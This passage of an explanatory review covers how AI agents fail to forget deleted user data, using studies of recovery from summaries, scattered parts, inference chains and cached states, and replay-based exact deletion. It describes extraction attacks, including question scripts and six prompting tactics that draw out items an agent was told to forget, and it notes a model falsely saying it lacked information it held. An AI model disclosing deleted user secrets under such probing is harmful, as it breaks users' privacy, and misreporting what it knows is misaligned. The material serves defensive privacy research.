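Saleh and colleagues also tried seven other ways of questioning the model, some with up to ten questions. Two of these were strategies trained by reinforcement learning, which did no better than a fixed script that recovered about 74% of the codes. Across all these tests, 3,081 of the 3,088 successful recoveries came on the first question. Nobody had told the model to withhold the code, so a plain question was usually enough. By contrast, the agents that Yao and colleagues told to forget sometimes revealed an item only after several differently worded attempts.

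### Codes rebuilt from separate parts

The result for scattered codes was no longer zero in a further test, where the memory held every part of the code and a rule for joining the parts. Each code had a region, a word and a number. After deletion, these three parts remained in separate labelled records, and Saleh and colleagues confirmed that the complete code appeared nowhere in the text given to the model.

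The table compares this arrangement with one where a complete copy remained. In each cell, the first figure is for 104 users built from familiar templates, and the second is for 104 built from new ones. The never-exposed twins recovered nothing.

| Model | Complete copy remains | Only separate parts remain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54%, 59% | 82%, 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 100%, 72% | 99%, 86% |
| Phi-3-medium | 96%, 97% | 92%, 92% |

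The models rebuilt between 62% and 99% of the codes, even though a search for the complete string would have found nothing to delete here. If one note gives the start of Alice's door code as 742 and another gives its ending as two zeros, neither contains 74200. The full purge and tombstone modes of the earlier audit both work by removing the exact string, so they could miss such pieces.

Qwen2.5-7B recovered more codes from the parts than from a complete copy in the same text, which suggests that recovery rates depend heavily on how well a model handles a particular prompt. A low rate from a 7-billion-parameter model might only mean that the model is bad at answering.

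When the number was missing from memory, no model produced a complete code. But Mistral still gave the region and the word for all 104 users in the first set, so an attacker would only need to guess the number. An audit that checks only for complete codes would count this as a successful deletion.

### Disclosures that the scoring missed

Saleh and colleagues measured no recovery in their first tests on Mistral and Phi-3, probably because of a scoring fault. The prompt's instructions were to put the answer inside an object called `final_prediction`, but the scoring program read it from a field called `value`, one level higher. A model that followed the instructions and gave the right code therefore scored zero.

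The researchers had missed the problem because Qwen often put its answer at the top level despite the instructions. They hadn't kept the raw replies from the first tests on the other two models, so they couldn't rescore them. They ran new tests on 200 users and kept everything. With the faulty format, Phi-3's official score was still zero, but its replies contained the code for 150 users. After the researchers changed the prompt to match the scoring program, Phi-3's official score was also 150, and Mistral's rose from zero to 141.

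The fault also affects the headline result. Saleh and colleagues obtained Qwen's 68% with the mismatched format. When they repeated the test with that format and saved the replies, the official count was 137 of 200, but 148 replies contained the code, so the true disclosure rate was probably a few points higher. In a later test, though, correcting the format lowered Qwen's score from 70% to 62%, so the wording of the format instruction also affects the model's answers.

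Searching the whole reply for the code avoids this kind of error. None of the twins' replies contained the code, so the looser rule produced no false positives among them. The search would still miss a paraphrase, and it doesn't distinguish between a code given as the answer and one mentioned for some other reason.

### Disclosure, write-back and later recall

An agent that reveals a deleted code may also save it again. Suppose somebody asks Alice's assistant for her code, the assistant finds it in an old summary, and the software saves the answer as a new memory. The code is now stored in another record that Alice doesn't know about.

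Saleh and colleagues separately scored whether the questioner recovered the code, whether the software wrote it back to memory, and whether the model gave it again in a new session with no access to the earlier questions. They also tested two remedies. A filter checks new memories against a keyed fingerprint of the deleted code and blocks exact matches. Closure deletion removes every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilds it from the remaining records. The results below are for Qwen and a fixed script of questions.

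| Treatment | Code recovered | Written back | Recalled in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source deletion | 73.5% | 73.5% | 51% |
| Source deletion and write filter | 73.5% | 0% | 68% |
| Closure deletion | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A single score that required all three events would be zero with the filter on, even though the agent revealed almost three quarters of the codes. The filter only stops new copies and leaves the old summary in place, so the model can read the code from it again in the next session.

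Blocking the write-back seemed to increase later recall, from 51% to 68%. To test this, the researchers started from identical memories and either saved the recovered code or didn't. With the corrected format, saving it raised recall from 64 to all 76 of the codes recovered earlier. With the faulty format, saving it lowered the official count from 72 to 55 because of where the model put its answer, although all 76 replies contained the code in both cases. On Mistral and Phi-3, saving the code changed recall by at most seven points in either direction.

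The filter has its own weakness with short secrets such as door codes, because it keeps a fingerprint of the secret after the deletion. Someone who obtained the fingerprint and its key could check every possible code against it, as with a leftover embedding. Saleh and colleagues keep both out of the questioner's reach, but a thief with access to the server might find them.

### Why one rate is 20% and the other two thirds

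In both audits, recovery requires that the summary kept the secret and that the agent then revealed it:

$$P(\text{recovered}) = P(\text{kept}) \times P(\text{revealed} \mid \text{kept}).$$

AfterDeleteBench's summary joins the text of all the records word for word, so it contains every code they stated, and the recovery rate depends only on how well the model answers. In the LongMemEval audit, a language model selected what to keep and often left out the token. With the full messages in memory and no deletion, Gemma revealed 79% of the tokens. If it revealed tokens from summaries equally often, its key-fact summaries must have kept about 27% of them to produce the 21% recovery rate ($0.27 \times 0.79 \approx 0.21$).

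An operator can't take either figure as the rate for a real product, because the rate depends on what the summariser keeps. A model instructed to preserve codes and account numbers would presumably keep more of them than Gemma did. Neither audit provides evidence that deleting the source weakens a copy already in the summary.

Saleh and colleagues point out that they had no control group of agents that read the code and kept the record. They can't say how often the model would have answered correctly before the deletion, so the 68% is not the share of accessible information that survived. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* includes this kind of control. Each of its 50 long dialogues has a version in which small talk replaces the user's request to forget, and a memory system gets credit for forgetting only if it remembered the fact in that version.

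None of the six memory systems tested passed every check on more than 2 of the 135 requests to forget. The checks included attempts to extract the fact and questions about facts that the system should have kept. With one language model, mem0 recalled 90% of the targeted facts when nobody had asked it to forget them, and it treated only 8.5% as forgotten after a request. LangMem treated 38% as forgotten with the same model, but it could then answer only 20% of the questions about unrelated facts.

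Many of these failures happened because the request never led to a deletion. One system, SimpleMem, compresses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them, so a later request can't change what they contain. In the two audits, the software did delete the source record, but Alice would see the same result either way.

*FORGETMENOT* (2026) found that, after complete deletion, ChatGPT had a leakage rate of 26.7% in one set of tests, compared with 0.6% for Claude and 0% for Gemini. ChatGPT still revealed details such as a visa approval and a bowel disease. These rates are harder to interpret than rates for random tokens, because an assistant might infer a health condition from other information it has about the user.

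### What random strings and complete records leave untested

Random strings make it easy to tell where an answer came from, but a summariser may treat them differently from ordinary facts. In the LongMemEval audit, switching to key-fact summaries cut extraction of the canaries by about 60%, while the share of ordinary questions that Gemma answered correctly fell only from 57% to 52%. Most of the facts users would ask about evidently survived. If Alice deletes a message about her allergy, the allergy may remain in a summary far more than 20% of the time.

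Testing for the allergy would also be harder. The summary might say that she avoids satay, which a search for "peanut" would miss, so a person or another model would have to judge whether a reply reveals the deleted fact. The never-exposed twin would also matter more, because a model can sometimes guess an allergy but almost never a string like XQ7-VIOLET-3829.

Closure deletion depends on being able to identify which records went into each summary. In AfterDeleteBench this was always possible, because the software built every summary itself by joining records with known identifiers. Saleh and colleagues call this an idealised upper bound. In the LongMemEval audit, each summary covered one session, so it was equally clear which summary to rewrite.

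An agent that has updated a profile of Alice for a year may have no record of which memories went into it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, argues that systems which merge memories into lossy summaries destroy the links that a complete deletion would need to follow. A developer would have to record those links as the agent writes each note, which creates other practical problems.

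Little is also known about how closure deletion affects the information that should remain. Saleh and colleagues found that the agent still answered correctly in all 100 cases they checked, but every answer had support in records other than the deleted one. They also rebuilt summaries by rejoining the remaining text, which leaves its wording unchanged. If a language model instead rewrites a year's profile without one message, it may drop or alter facts that Alice wanted to keep.

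Even if the links between records were complete, an agent could still work out a deleted fact from records with no connection to the deleted message. *MemCut* (2026) examines this problem.

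## Deleted facts that can be inferred from other records

Suppose Alice deletes the message in which she told her assistant about her peanut allergy, and the software also removes every summary that drew on it. Three other notes remain:

- $e_1$: Alice renewed her prescription for an adrenaline injector.
- $e_2$: Alice asked a restaurant to leave the peanut sauce off her noodles.
- $e_3$: Alice sent back a snack box because it contained peanuts.

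None of these notes includes the allergy. The injector could be for bee stings, and people who avoid peanuts may just dislike them. But the injector note combined with either of the others makes a peanut allergy the obvious explanation.

### Sufficient sets and cuts

*MemCut* provides terms for this situation. The disclosure $D$ is the set of records that state the fact, and the evidence is the set of records that support it without stating it. A minimal sufficient set is a combination of evidence records that implies the fact, but no longer does so if any one of them is missing. A cut is a group of evidence records that includes at least one from every minimal sufficient set. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the collection of these sets and $X$ is everything the software deletes, the deletion forgets the fact when

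$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}.$$

For Alice's allergy, the minimal sufficient sets are $\{e_1, e_2\}$ and $\{e_1, e_3\}$. The smallest cut is $\{e_1\}$, the injector note, because both sets contain it. Deleting both food notes also prevents the inference, but deleting only one leaves the other set complete.

### 456 secrets in fifteen conversations

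*MemCut* defines 456 fictional secrets and the evidence for each, then uses GPT-6 to write the dialogue. The secrets are spread over fifteen conversations, which average 2,893 messages and last one to three months. A typical secret has eight evidence messages in eight different sessions, which form about 16 minimal sufficient sets. Each secret also has about 27 messages that resemble the evidence but don't support the fact. The smallest cut, meaning the fewest messages that must be deleted to break every sufficient set, averages three messages and never exceeds five.

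The secrets divide almost evenly into four types:

- **Fact assembly** joins details about one thing. A code name, a site visit and an address might identify a company that somebody plans to buy.
- **Relation chains** link different people or organisations, such as a firm, its owner and the owner's spouse.
- **Aggregation** combines values, such as several payments that add up to a debt.
- **Temporal reasoning** puts events in order. An offer, a revision and a withdrawal together show what currently holds.

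In the recovery test, a model answered a question with four options or declined to answer. The wrong options differed from the right one in a single detail, and an answer counted only if the model got it right with the options in both orders. Qwen3.8-Flash recovered 96% to 99% of secrets when given all the evidence for each one. It recovered none when given only the most revealing message, only the question, or the whole conversation without the disclosure and evidence. A correct answer therefore requires several evidence messages.

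### Native and residual recovery

Native recovery is the share of secrets that the agent reveals when it searches its own memory for the answer. Residual recovery skips the search and gives the same model every surviving record that came from the disclosure or the evidence. The hidden-risk share measures the gap between them:

$$\text{hidden-risk share} = \frac{\text{residual} - \text{native}}{\text{residual}}.$$

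In one test with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, native recovery after deletion was 10.3% and residual recovery was 44.3%. The agent's searches therefore missed 77% of the secrets that the model could still work out from the records, a hidden-risk share of $(44.3 - 10.3)/44.3$.

Residual recovery is measured under easier conditions than a realistic attack. The model receives only the relevant records, which a thief would have to find among thousands, and it sees the right answer among the options. Residual recovery can also understate what the records imply. For aggregation secrets, deleting the disclosure lowered residual recovery by 15 points on average, partly because the model then had to do the arithmetic itself.

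### Recovery after three kinds of deletion

The researchers tested five memory designs with four models each. They first deleted the disclosure and everything derived from it. In a more thorough version, the software also searched the memory using the user's request and deleted the ten best matches. In the most thorough version, a model read the top twenty matches and chose ten to delete.

The table shows the range across the four models for the mildest and most thorough versions. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search stored text and add the results to the prompt.

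| Memory design | What it stores | Native, disclosure deleted | Residual, disclosure deleted | Native, ten more deleted | Residual, ten more deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn RAG | Individual messages, word for word | 57–60% | 96–99% | 8–11% | 41–46% |
| Session RAG | Whole sessions, word for word | 17–29% | 97–99% | 4–11% | 54–64% |
| MemoryBank | Messages and daily summaries | 40–44% | 93–99% | 13–17% | 72–76% |
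| Nemori | Narratives based on parts of the conversation | 53–65% | 85–94% | 25–33% | 52–57% |
| LightMem | Consolidated summaries without the original text | 63–77% | 89–94% | 20–23% | 39–43% |

Deleting the disclosure made the agents appear to retain less information than they did. In Turn RAG, native recovery fell from 91–95% to 57–60%, while residual recovery stayed above 96%. Ten well-chosen deletions could have removed all the evidence for any secret, but deleting the ten best matches left residual recovery at 48–86% across all designs, and letting a model choose the ten left it at 39–76%.

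### Evidence that the search doesn't find

The main problem was that the search often missed evidence messages, and the model could only delete messages that the search returned. On average, the top twenty matches contained 4.5 of a secret's roughly eight evidence messages in Turn RAG and LightMem, and only three in MemoryBank.

The researchers varied the number of matches and the number of deletions separately on 144 of the secrets. These are the results for Turn RAG with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

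| Matches the model could choose from | Messages deleted | Deleted messages that were not evidence | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 20 | 20 | 15.5 | 51% |
| 60 | 10 | 4.5 | 40% |

Deleting all twenty matches instead of ten barely reduced recovery and deleted ten more of the user's unrelated messages. Choosing ten from a longer list reduced recovery and deleted fewer unrelated messages.

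One secret in the benchmark is that the user's company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. The inference has four links: the company hired Arden Advisory, Nina Shah owns Arden, Nina is married to Ravi Shah, and Ravi is the finance chief. Two messages support each link, so breaking a link means deleting both. When the search returned twenty matches, they included one message about the hiring and one about the ownership. The model deleted both, but the secret could still be inferred because every link had at least one message left. The other five ranked between 22nd and 141st, among similar but unrelated messages such as a booking at the Arden Hotel and a note about a different Nina.

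The list of thirty matches included the second message about the hiring, but the model kept that message, perhaps because it read like a routine record. With fifty matches, the model deleted both messages about the marriage (an invitation to dinner and an anniversary booking), which finally broke the chain of inference.

Relation chains like this one have the smallest cuts but were the hardest type to forget. Excluding Session RAG, residual recovery after the most thorough deletion averaged 72% for relation chains and 24% for aggregation. The evidence for a relation chain mentions the right people and firms but shares few other words with the request. Searching for every message that mentions Arden, Nina or Ravi might have found a complete cut, but nobody has tested that as a deletion method.

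Summaries don't explain these failures. Turn RAG creates no summaries, yet its residual recovery after the most thorough deletion was about the same as that of LightMem, which stores only consolidated summaries. Closure deletion wouldn't solve the problem either, because the agent didn't derive the evidence from the disclosure. Most of the evidence was already in memory when the user disclosed the secret.

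The researchers deliberately planted redundant evidence of the secrets they tested, so the results don't show how often real conversations contain such evidence. The deletion methods were also simple, making only one search per request. A system that searched repeatedly and checked whether the fact could still be inferred from the remaining records might do considerably better.

### Whether an inference counts as a trace

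A serious objection to calling any of this a failure to forget is that a twin of Alice's assistant that never saw the disclosure would hold the same three notes and could infer her allergy just as well. Deleting the disclosure from Turn RAG leaves roughly what such a twin would have, so by that standard even 99% residual recovery is compatible with a successful deletion. Yao and colleagues, who define forgetting by comparison with a twin, say their guarantee does not cover correlates of the deleted item.

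Saleh and colleagues, by contrast, count a correct reconstruction as a disclosure even if the twin can produce it too. This case didn't arise in their test with codes split into parts, because the twins never had the parts.

In *MemLeak*, Wang and Zhang (2026) take the opposite position to the objection. They consider a fact forgotten only if nobody can recover it from the data the system still holds about that user. Using Alice's own photos to work out something she had deleted would therefore count as a leak. They exclude general knowledge, so recognising Paris in a photo of the Eiffel Tower would not count.

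The test covered 300 facts about 38 fictional users whose assistants stored both text and images. In one case, a user deleted a preference for diving in warm tropical water. The remaining photos, filed under other facts, showed a dive watch and a coral reef, and a model that can read images inferred the preference from them. The table gives the share of deleted facts that models recovered from different material.

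| What the model could see | Facts recovered |
|---|---|
| Neither images nor text about the user | 0% |
| Images from unrelated users | 0.3% |
| The user's images filed under other facts | 12.0% |
| The text of the user's other facts | 18.3% |

These controls show that the model needed the user's own data, but not that the user had to have stated the deleted fact. The model would presumably do as well with the data of a twin who had the same photos but never stated the fact. Wang and Zhang's result therefore doesn't answer the objection. The two sides disagree about what forgetting should mean, and measuring recovery more accurately won't settle that disagreement.

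The 18.3% rate in *MemLeak* is far below the 85% to 99% in *MemCut* after the disclosure was gone. This is probably because *MemCut* supplies enough evidence to infer every secret, while many of the facts in *MemLeak* may have had little support in the rest of the user's data. Both studies use fictional profiles, so neither rate is a good estimate for a real user.

### What a broader duty would cost

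If forgetting means matching the twin, the assistant has to delete the message about the allergy and everything it derived from that message. Some systems aim for something close to this. *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of agent memory systems, includes one system's instructions to the model that selects records for deletion. The model should select every record that states the fact, including replies that repeat it, but not records that only share its topic. Under those instructions, Alice's three notes would probably stay.

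That may be all she wants if she is withdrawing a particular message. But if she wants to keep a colleague who also uses the assistant from learning about her allergy, it helps little, and the assistant would also need to find and delete a cut.

Researchers who remove facts from model weights call the corresponding task deep unlearning. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a fact can have several minimal sets of supporting facts to remove. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as tracing a fact back to the premises that imply it. In an agent's memory, the choice between cuts matters to the user. Alice's smallest cut removes the note about her injector, which the assistant might need when the prescription next runs out. The other cut removes two notes that could help the assistant keep peanuts out of her meals.

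Automatic deletion also removes notes unrelated to the fact. In the three *MemCut* designs that write summaries, about six of the ten messages that the model chose to delete were not evidence of the fact. The researchers did not measure how well the agents worked afterwards. When Wang and Zhang had a model look for related photos, recovery from images fell from 12.0% to 2.0%, but the model marked 21% of the users' remaining photos for removal. They did not test a similar remedy for text. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, LangMem deleted a user's street address although no request had mentioned it.

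The extra deletions can reveal the secret. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, where an employee's salary can be predicted from team and job title, but only in the higher pay bands. If the database deletes the team and title only when that prediction works, anyone who notices the gaps learns that the salary was probably high. In Alice's case, someone with an old backup could compare it with the current memory and see that the missing notes were all about injectors and peanuts.

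Chakraborty and colleagues warn that new data can make a deleted value inferable again. If the assistant deletes the injector note and Alice renews the prescription next year, the new note again completes both sets of notes sufficient to infer the allergy. To catch this, the assistant would have to check new notes against the allergy, which requires keeping some record of the fact it was supposed to forget.

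### A limit set at the time of disclosure

An intermediate standard comes from database research. Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies*, require that a deletion leave no more ways to infer a value than existed just before somebody entered it. For a value $c$, this means roughly

$$\mathrm{dep}(c \mid \text{after deletion}) \subseteq \mathrm{dep}(c \mid \text{before entry}),$$

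where $\mathrm{dep}$ is the set of known links through which other stored data could reveal $c$.

The order in which facts were stored therefore matters. Phone numbers in Irvine, California, have one of two area codes. If a database stores a person's area code first and their city later, deleting the area code requires deleting the city too, because the city now narrows the area code to two possibilities. If the city was stored first, it can stay.

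Suppose the injector and restaurant notes existed before Alice mentioned her allergy, and the snack-box note came later. The three standards would then require different deletions in addition to the message and everything derived from it:

| Standard | Further notes to delete |
|---|---|
| The assistant matches a never-exposed twin | None |
| No new ways to infer the allergy since Alice mentioned it | The snack-box note or the injector note |
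| Nobody can infer the allergy from what remains | The injector note, or both food notes |

Under the intermediate standard, the assistant could delete the snack-box note and keep the other two, even though it could still infer the allergy from them. Most of the evidence in *MemCut* could also stay under this standard.

On five datasets, this standard required few extra deletions on average, but the method starts from a list of rules about which values depend on which. A company database may have such rules for area codes or salaries. An agent's notes have no rule connecting injectors, noodles and allergies, so a language model would have to infer the connections each time someone asked the agent to forget something.

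## Replaying a session as if the deleted item had never been read

An assistant that matches a twin that never read the deleted item may still keep notes from which it could work out Alice's allergy. Matching the twin is otherwise a strict standard, because every later reply, summary and cached state must be what the twin would have produced. *Forgetting Without Restarting*, by Yao and colleagues, defines this standard formally and describes a method that meets it under certain conditions. The software returns the agent to the moment before it read the item, then reruns the rest of the session without that item.

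### The session and its twin

Yao and colleagues describe a session as a series of $T$ steps. At each step the agent receives one observation, such as a message, a retrieved memory or a tool result, and responds to it. If $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $R_t$ is the agent's state afterwards, then

$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t; \theta).$$

The state includes the KV cache, the agent's working notes and any tool calls it has planned but not yet made. $F$ stands for everything the model and its surrounding software do in one step, and $\theta$ for the model's fixed weights.

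Suppose the item to forget, $z$, first appears at step $\tau$. The twin starts in the same state and receives the same observations, except that $o_\tau$ no longer contains $z$. If the twin's states are $R_t^{-z}$, a forgetting procedure $U$ is exact when

$$U(R_T, z) = R_T^{-z}.$$

For agents that choose their words partly at random, the definition requires only similar behaviour:

$$D(P, Q) \le \varepsilon,$$

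where $P$ is the probability distribution of the agent's behaviour after forgetting, $Q$ is the twin's, and $D$ measures how far apart the two are.

After exact forgetting, a thief who copied the whole cache would learn no more about Alice's door code than they would from the twin's cache. The approximate definition doesn't protect her from that thief, because an agent could meet it by behaving just like the twin while its cache still contained the code. Learned cache erasure has the same weakness.

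### Which parts of the session are clean

Take a session of 20 steps in which Alice gives her door code at step 15. The agent and its twin start in the same state and read the same observation at step 1, so they are in the same state after step 1. The same reasoning applies to step 2 and every step up to 14. In general,

$$R_t = R_t^{-z} \quad \text{for all } t \le \tau - 1.$$

This is the first lemma. The real session has already computed the twin's first 14 states, and the software can reuse them.

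The other lemma concerns everything from step 15 onwards. It assumes that the software records which inputs the agent used to produce each reply, plan and summary. A running agent adds items and links to this record but never removes them, so the set of items that may depend on the code can only grow. Each step also reads the whole previous state. From step 15 that state may depend on the code, so the record contains a path from the code to everything the agent produces afterwards.

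Some of those later items may be unaffected. A weather report that the agent fetched at step 17 probably has nothing to do with Alice's door. But certifying the agent's reply about the weather as clean would require proof that the model didn't use any part of the state that depended on the code. A record of whole messages and replies can't provide that proof, so only the items from before step 15 can be certified as clean.

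The lemma doesn't apply to designs that restrict what each computation can read. When Li's software computed the cache entries for each block of notes independently, one block's entries could not depend on another block, so it could delete one block and keep the entries for the others.

### The replay theorem

Replay works as follows in the 20-step session:

1. The software looks up where the code first entered the session, which is step 15.
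2. It cuts the KV cache back to the end of step 14 and restores the tools' environment from a snapshot of that moment.
3. It runs step 15 on Alice's message without the code, and the model writes a new reply.
4. It runs steps 16 to 20 on the other observations, and the model writes new replies, notes and plans.

The theorem is that this procedure reaches the twin's final state exactly, given three assumptions:

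- The same state and observation always produce the same result, either because decoding is deterministic or because the software reuses the same random numbers.
- The observations during replay are the ones the twin would have received.
- The agent has taken no permanent action in the outside world since step 15, so the software can restore the environment and reproduce the tool results.

The proof is similar to that of the first lemma. After the restoration, the replayed agent and the twin are both in state $R_{14}$. At step 15 both read Alice's message without the code, and because $F$ is deterministic, they end the step in the same state. The same argument applies to steps 16 to 20, so the replayed agent ends in $R_{20}^{-z}$.

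Replay runs $F$ once for each step from $\tau$ to $T$, so the number of recomputed steps is

$$T - \tau + 1 = 20 - 15 + 1 = 6.$$

A full restart would take 20 steps, 3.3 times as many as the replay. If Alice had given the code at step 2, replay would take 19 steps and save only one. The saving also depends on having a checkpoint just before the item. If the last one before it were at the end of step 12, the software would have to replay eight steps, but the result would be equally exact.

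An exact method that can only read what the real session stored and run $F$ cannot always do better. In the worst case, the code changes every state from step 15 onwards, so the latest of the twin's states in storage is $R_{14}$. Each run of $F$ advances the twin by one step, so reaching step 20 takes at least six runs.

These are counts of steps, not tokens, and the time and compute per step can vary greatly. The model can process a long tool result in a single prefill pass, but it has to write a new reply one token at a time.

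### Tests on three agent suites

Yao and colleagues built their test sessions from 100 LongMemEval conversations, 100 ToolSandbox tool-use tasks and 80 tasks from AgentDojo, which is used to test agents against planted instructions. In each session, the agent first did unrelated work, then read the item in a retrieved memory or a tool result, and later used it in at least one answer, summary or plan. In the main test, twelve more turns followed the item.

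The researchers copied the final state of each Llama-3.1-8B session, applied a different forgetting method to each copy, and gave the agent a new task. They counted a leak if the deleted item appeared in the answer, a tool call or a new memory. The last column of the table shows how much the agent's tool calls differed from those after a full restart, where 0 means no difference.

| Method | LongMemEval | ToolSandbox | AgentDojo | Difference in actions |
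|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 |
| Delete the memory record | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% | 0.39 |
| Remove the source, keep what the agent wrote from it | 84% | 94% | 39% | 0.33 |
| Remove the source and everything derived from it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.22 |
| Replay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Full restart | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Deleting the memory record made no difference because the running session still had the item in its context, notes and cache. Deleting a record can still keep the item out of a new session that loads its memories afresh, unless that session loads a summary containing the same item.

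Removing everything derived from the item stopped the leaks but left the agent without a summary or plan that its twin would have had. Replay rewrites them from the remaining information, which is why the agent's actions after replay matched those after a full restart.

In a further test, the researchers let the model choose words at random but gave replay and the full restart the same random numbers. The two produced identical text in all 450 comparisons. The theorem predicts this, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended. When replay and the full restart used different random numbers, four measures of behaviour showed no detectable difference between them. Yao and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the two are equivalent, although the same test did detect a difference for a method that only blanked out forbidden strings.

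Replay recomputed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for a full restart. Most of that reduction is available without the new method, because a restart that reused the cached prefix, as many commercial services do, recomputed only 202 tokens. The rest came from sessions in which half the turns after the item did not depend on it. Replay could process the old text of those turns instead of having the model write it again. That requires knowing which turns were unaffected, and by the second lemma, an ordinary record of inputs and outputs is not enough to determine this. When all the later turns depended on the item, replay and the cached restart required the same amount of computation.

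### Why removing only the span still leaked

Removing only the item's own entries from the KV cache left leaks in 13% of AgentDojo sessions, 63% of LongMemEval sessions and 93% of ToolSandbox sessions (30 sessions per suite). Yao and colleagues attribute the leaks to the surrounding cache entries, which the model had computed with the item in context.

Those entries probably contributed, but copies of the item in the text could explain most of the leaks. The agent had already used the item in an answer, summary or plan, and removing the original span left that writing in the session. Results for the method that removed the source but kept the agent's own writing support this explanation. That method recomputed about 200 tokens, nearly the same number as a restart with a cached prefix, so it apparently processed the later text again without the source. It still leaked at least as often as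 span removal on every suite. It didn't leak when the agent had not yet written anything based on the item.

The 93% figure is therefore good evidence that removing a span is unsafe in a working agent, but poor evidence of how much the cached states alone reveal. Memento's passcode test measures the cached states' contribution better, because its summaries contained no text about the passcode.

Span removal also disrupted the agent's work. Its actions differed from those after a full restart by 0.47, compared with 0.38 when the researchers removed nothing. If Alice's software removed only her message from the cache, the assistant might perform worse and still retain her code.

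### A preference the agent acts on without mentioning

Yao and colleagues tested the revoked preference between two similar providers in 30 scenarios, each in two versions with the providers in opposite orders. After replay, the agent avoided the formerly excluded provider 32% of the time, the same rate as the twin. When the source was removed but the agent's notes were kept, the agent had avoided that provider 80% of the time, although it never stated the reason.

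An obvious remedy is to blank out the information everywhere, but its success depends on which strings the software searches for. With the original list of forbidden strings, the agent still avoided the provider every time. After the researchers added the provider's name to the list, blanking out every match, including those in the agent's summary, reduced avoidance to 35%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 32%. Removing the source but keeping the notes still resulted in 80% avoidance, even with the longer list.

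Blanking out text can therefore work if somebody knows every relevant word and every place to look. That is harder for a preference than for a door code, because an agent can word a preference in many more ways. "Alice would rather not use Northside Couriers" might become "book the other firm" in the agent's plan. Replay removes the paraphrase without anyone having to recognise it, because it discards the plan and has the model write another.

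### Instructions to forget

The 0% for instructions on AgentDojo comes from a task that gave the agent no reason to mention the item. Yao and colleagues also tried six ways to draw it out, which together succeeded in all 30 sessions per suite. They gave the agent a related task, asked about the item directly, had the agent think aloud, asked what it had been told to forget, asked for a list of what it knew, and supplied the start of a sentence to complete. Asking what it had been told to forget worked 87% to 100% of the time on its own.

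*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* suggests that a more capable model wouldn't be enough to keep the secret, though it might do better. Besides the memory systems, the benchmark tested two models with the entire conversation in their prompts, including the request to forget. GPT-5.6-Luna correctly treated 27% of the targeted facts as forgotten, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so for 54%. Under attempts to extract the facts, they scored 28% and 33%, respectively.

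DeepSeek also failed 81 questions about facts that nobody had asked it to forget. In 66 of those cases, it replied that it didn't have the information. A user might think the assistant had forgotten the right thing until she asked about something else. Across the 135 requests, DeepSeek passed every check on one request and GPT-5.6-Luna on none.

Withdrawn information can also influence a model in the opposite direction. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told models to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, B has both, so it is still the right choice after the user withdraws its priority. Ten open models chose correctly only 47% of the time in cases like this, compared with 93% when the withdrawal changed the right answer. They often rejected the candidate that had lost priority,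 even though it still had the highest score.

A twin that had never read about the priority would only compare the scores. The model instead treated the retraction as a reason to avoid B, so its choice still depended on the withdrawn information. Having the models reason briefly in writing raised accuracy from 47% to 75%. Instructing five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only about three percentage points on average across four sets of problems.

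Older information also interferes when a user replaces it instead of withdrawing it. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models long lists in which 46 items changed value repeatedly, then asked for the latest values. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of changes grew, and most wrong answers were old values. An instruction to forget all previous values of an item improved accuracy by less than ten points after 100 changes. The remaining errors clustered around the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to the values just before it.

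Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange: a question about the values so far, an invented answer and the start of a new task. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 changes as it normally did after 30 to 45. The exchange only made the models less likely to use the old values, which were still in the context. The models in that study date from before May 2025.

Newer models still make this mistake on harder tasks. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, but each answered all 40 correctly when given a short statement of the current state instead of the history. Newer models have since replaced both. These results suggest that an agent may do better with a clean context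 than with a long one plus instructions about what to ignore.

Guo and colleagues also found that two smaller models still held the correct current value internally when they answered with an old one. A probe of their internal states gave the current value an average probability of 85% in one model and 82% in the other, compared with 3% to 6% in a control with shuffled labels.

Better recall doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Across 2,000 dialogues, *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (2026) found that models with stronger recall were not correspondingly better at ignoring what they should forget. Training can help with outward behaviour. The models in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* withheld the right knowledge with up to 95% accuracy, but they still carried the correct answer as far as the last layer.

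### Getting the same result twice

The theorem assumes that running the same step twice gives the same result. Language models often give different results even at temperature zero, where they always choose the most likely next token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a graphics processor can repeat the same multiplication exactly, so parallel hardware doesn't fully explain the variation. As *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) summarises the lab's explanation, servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total and occasionally a different word. In the lab's test, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different texts.

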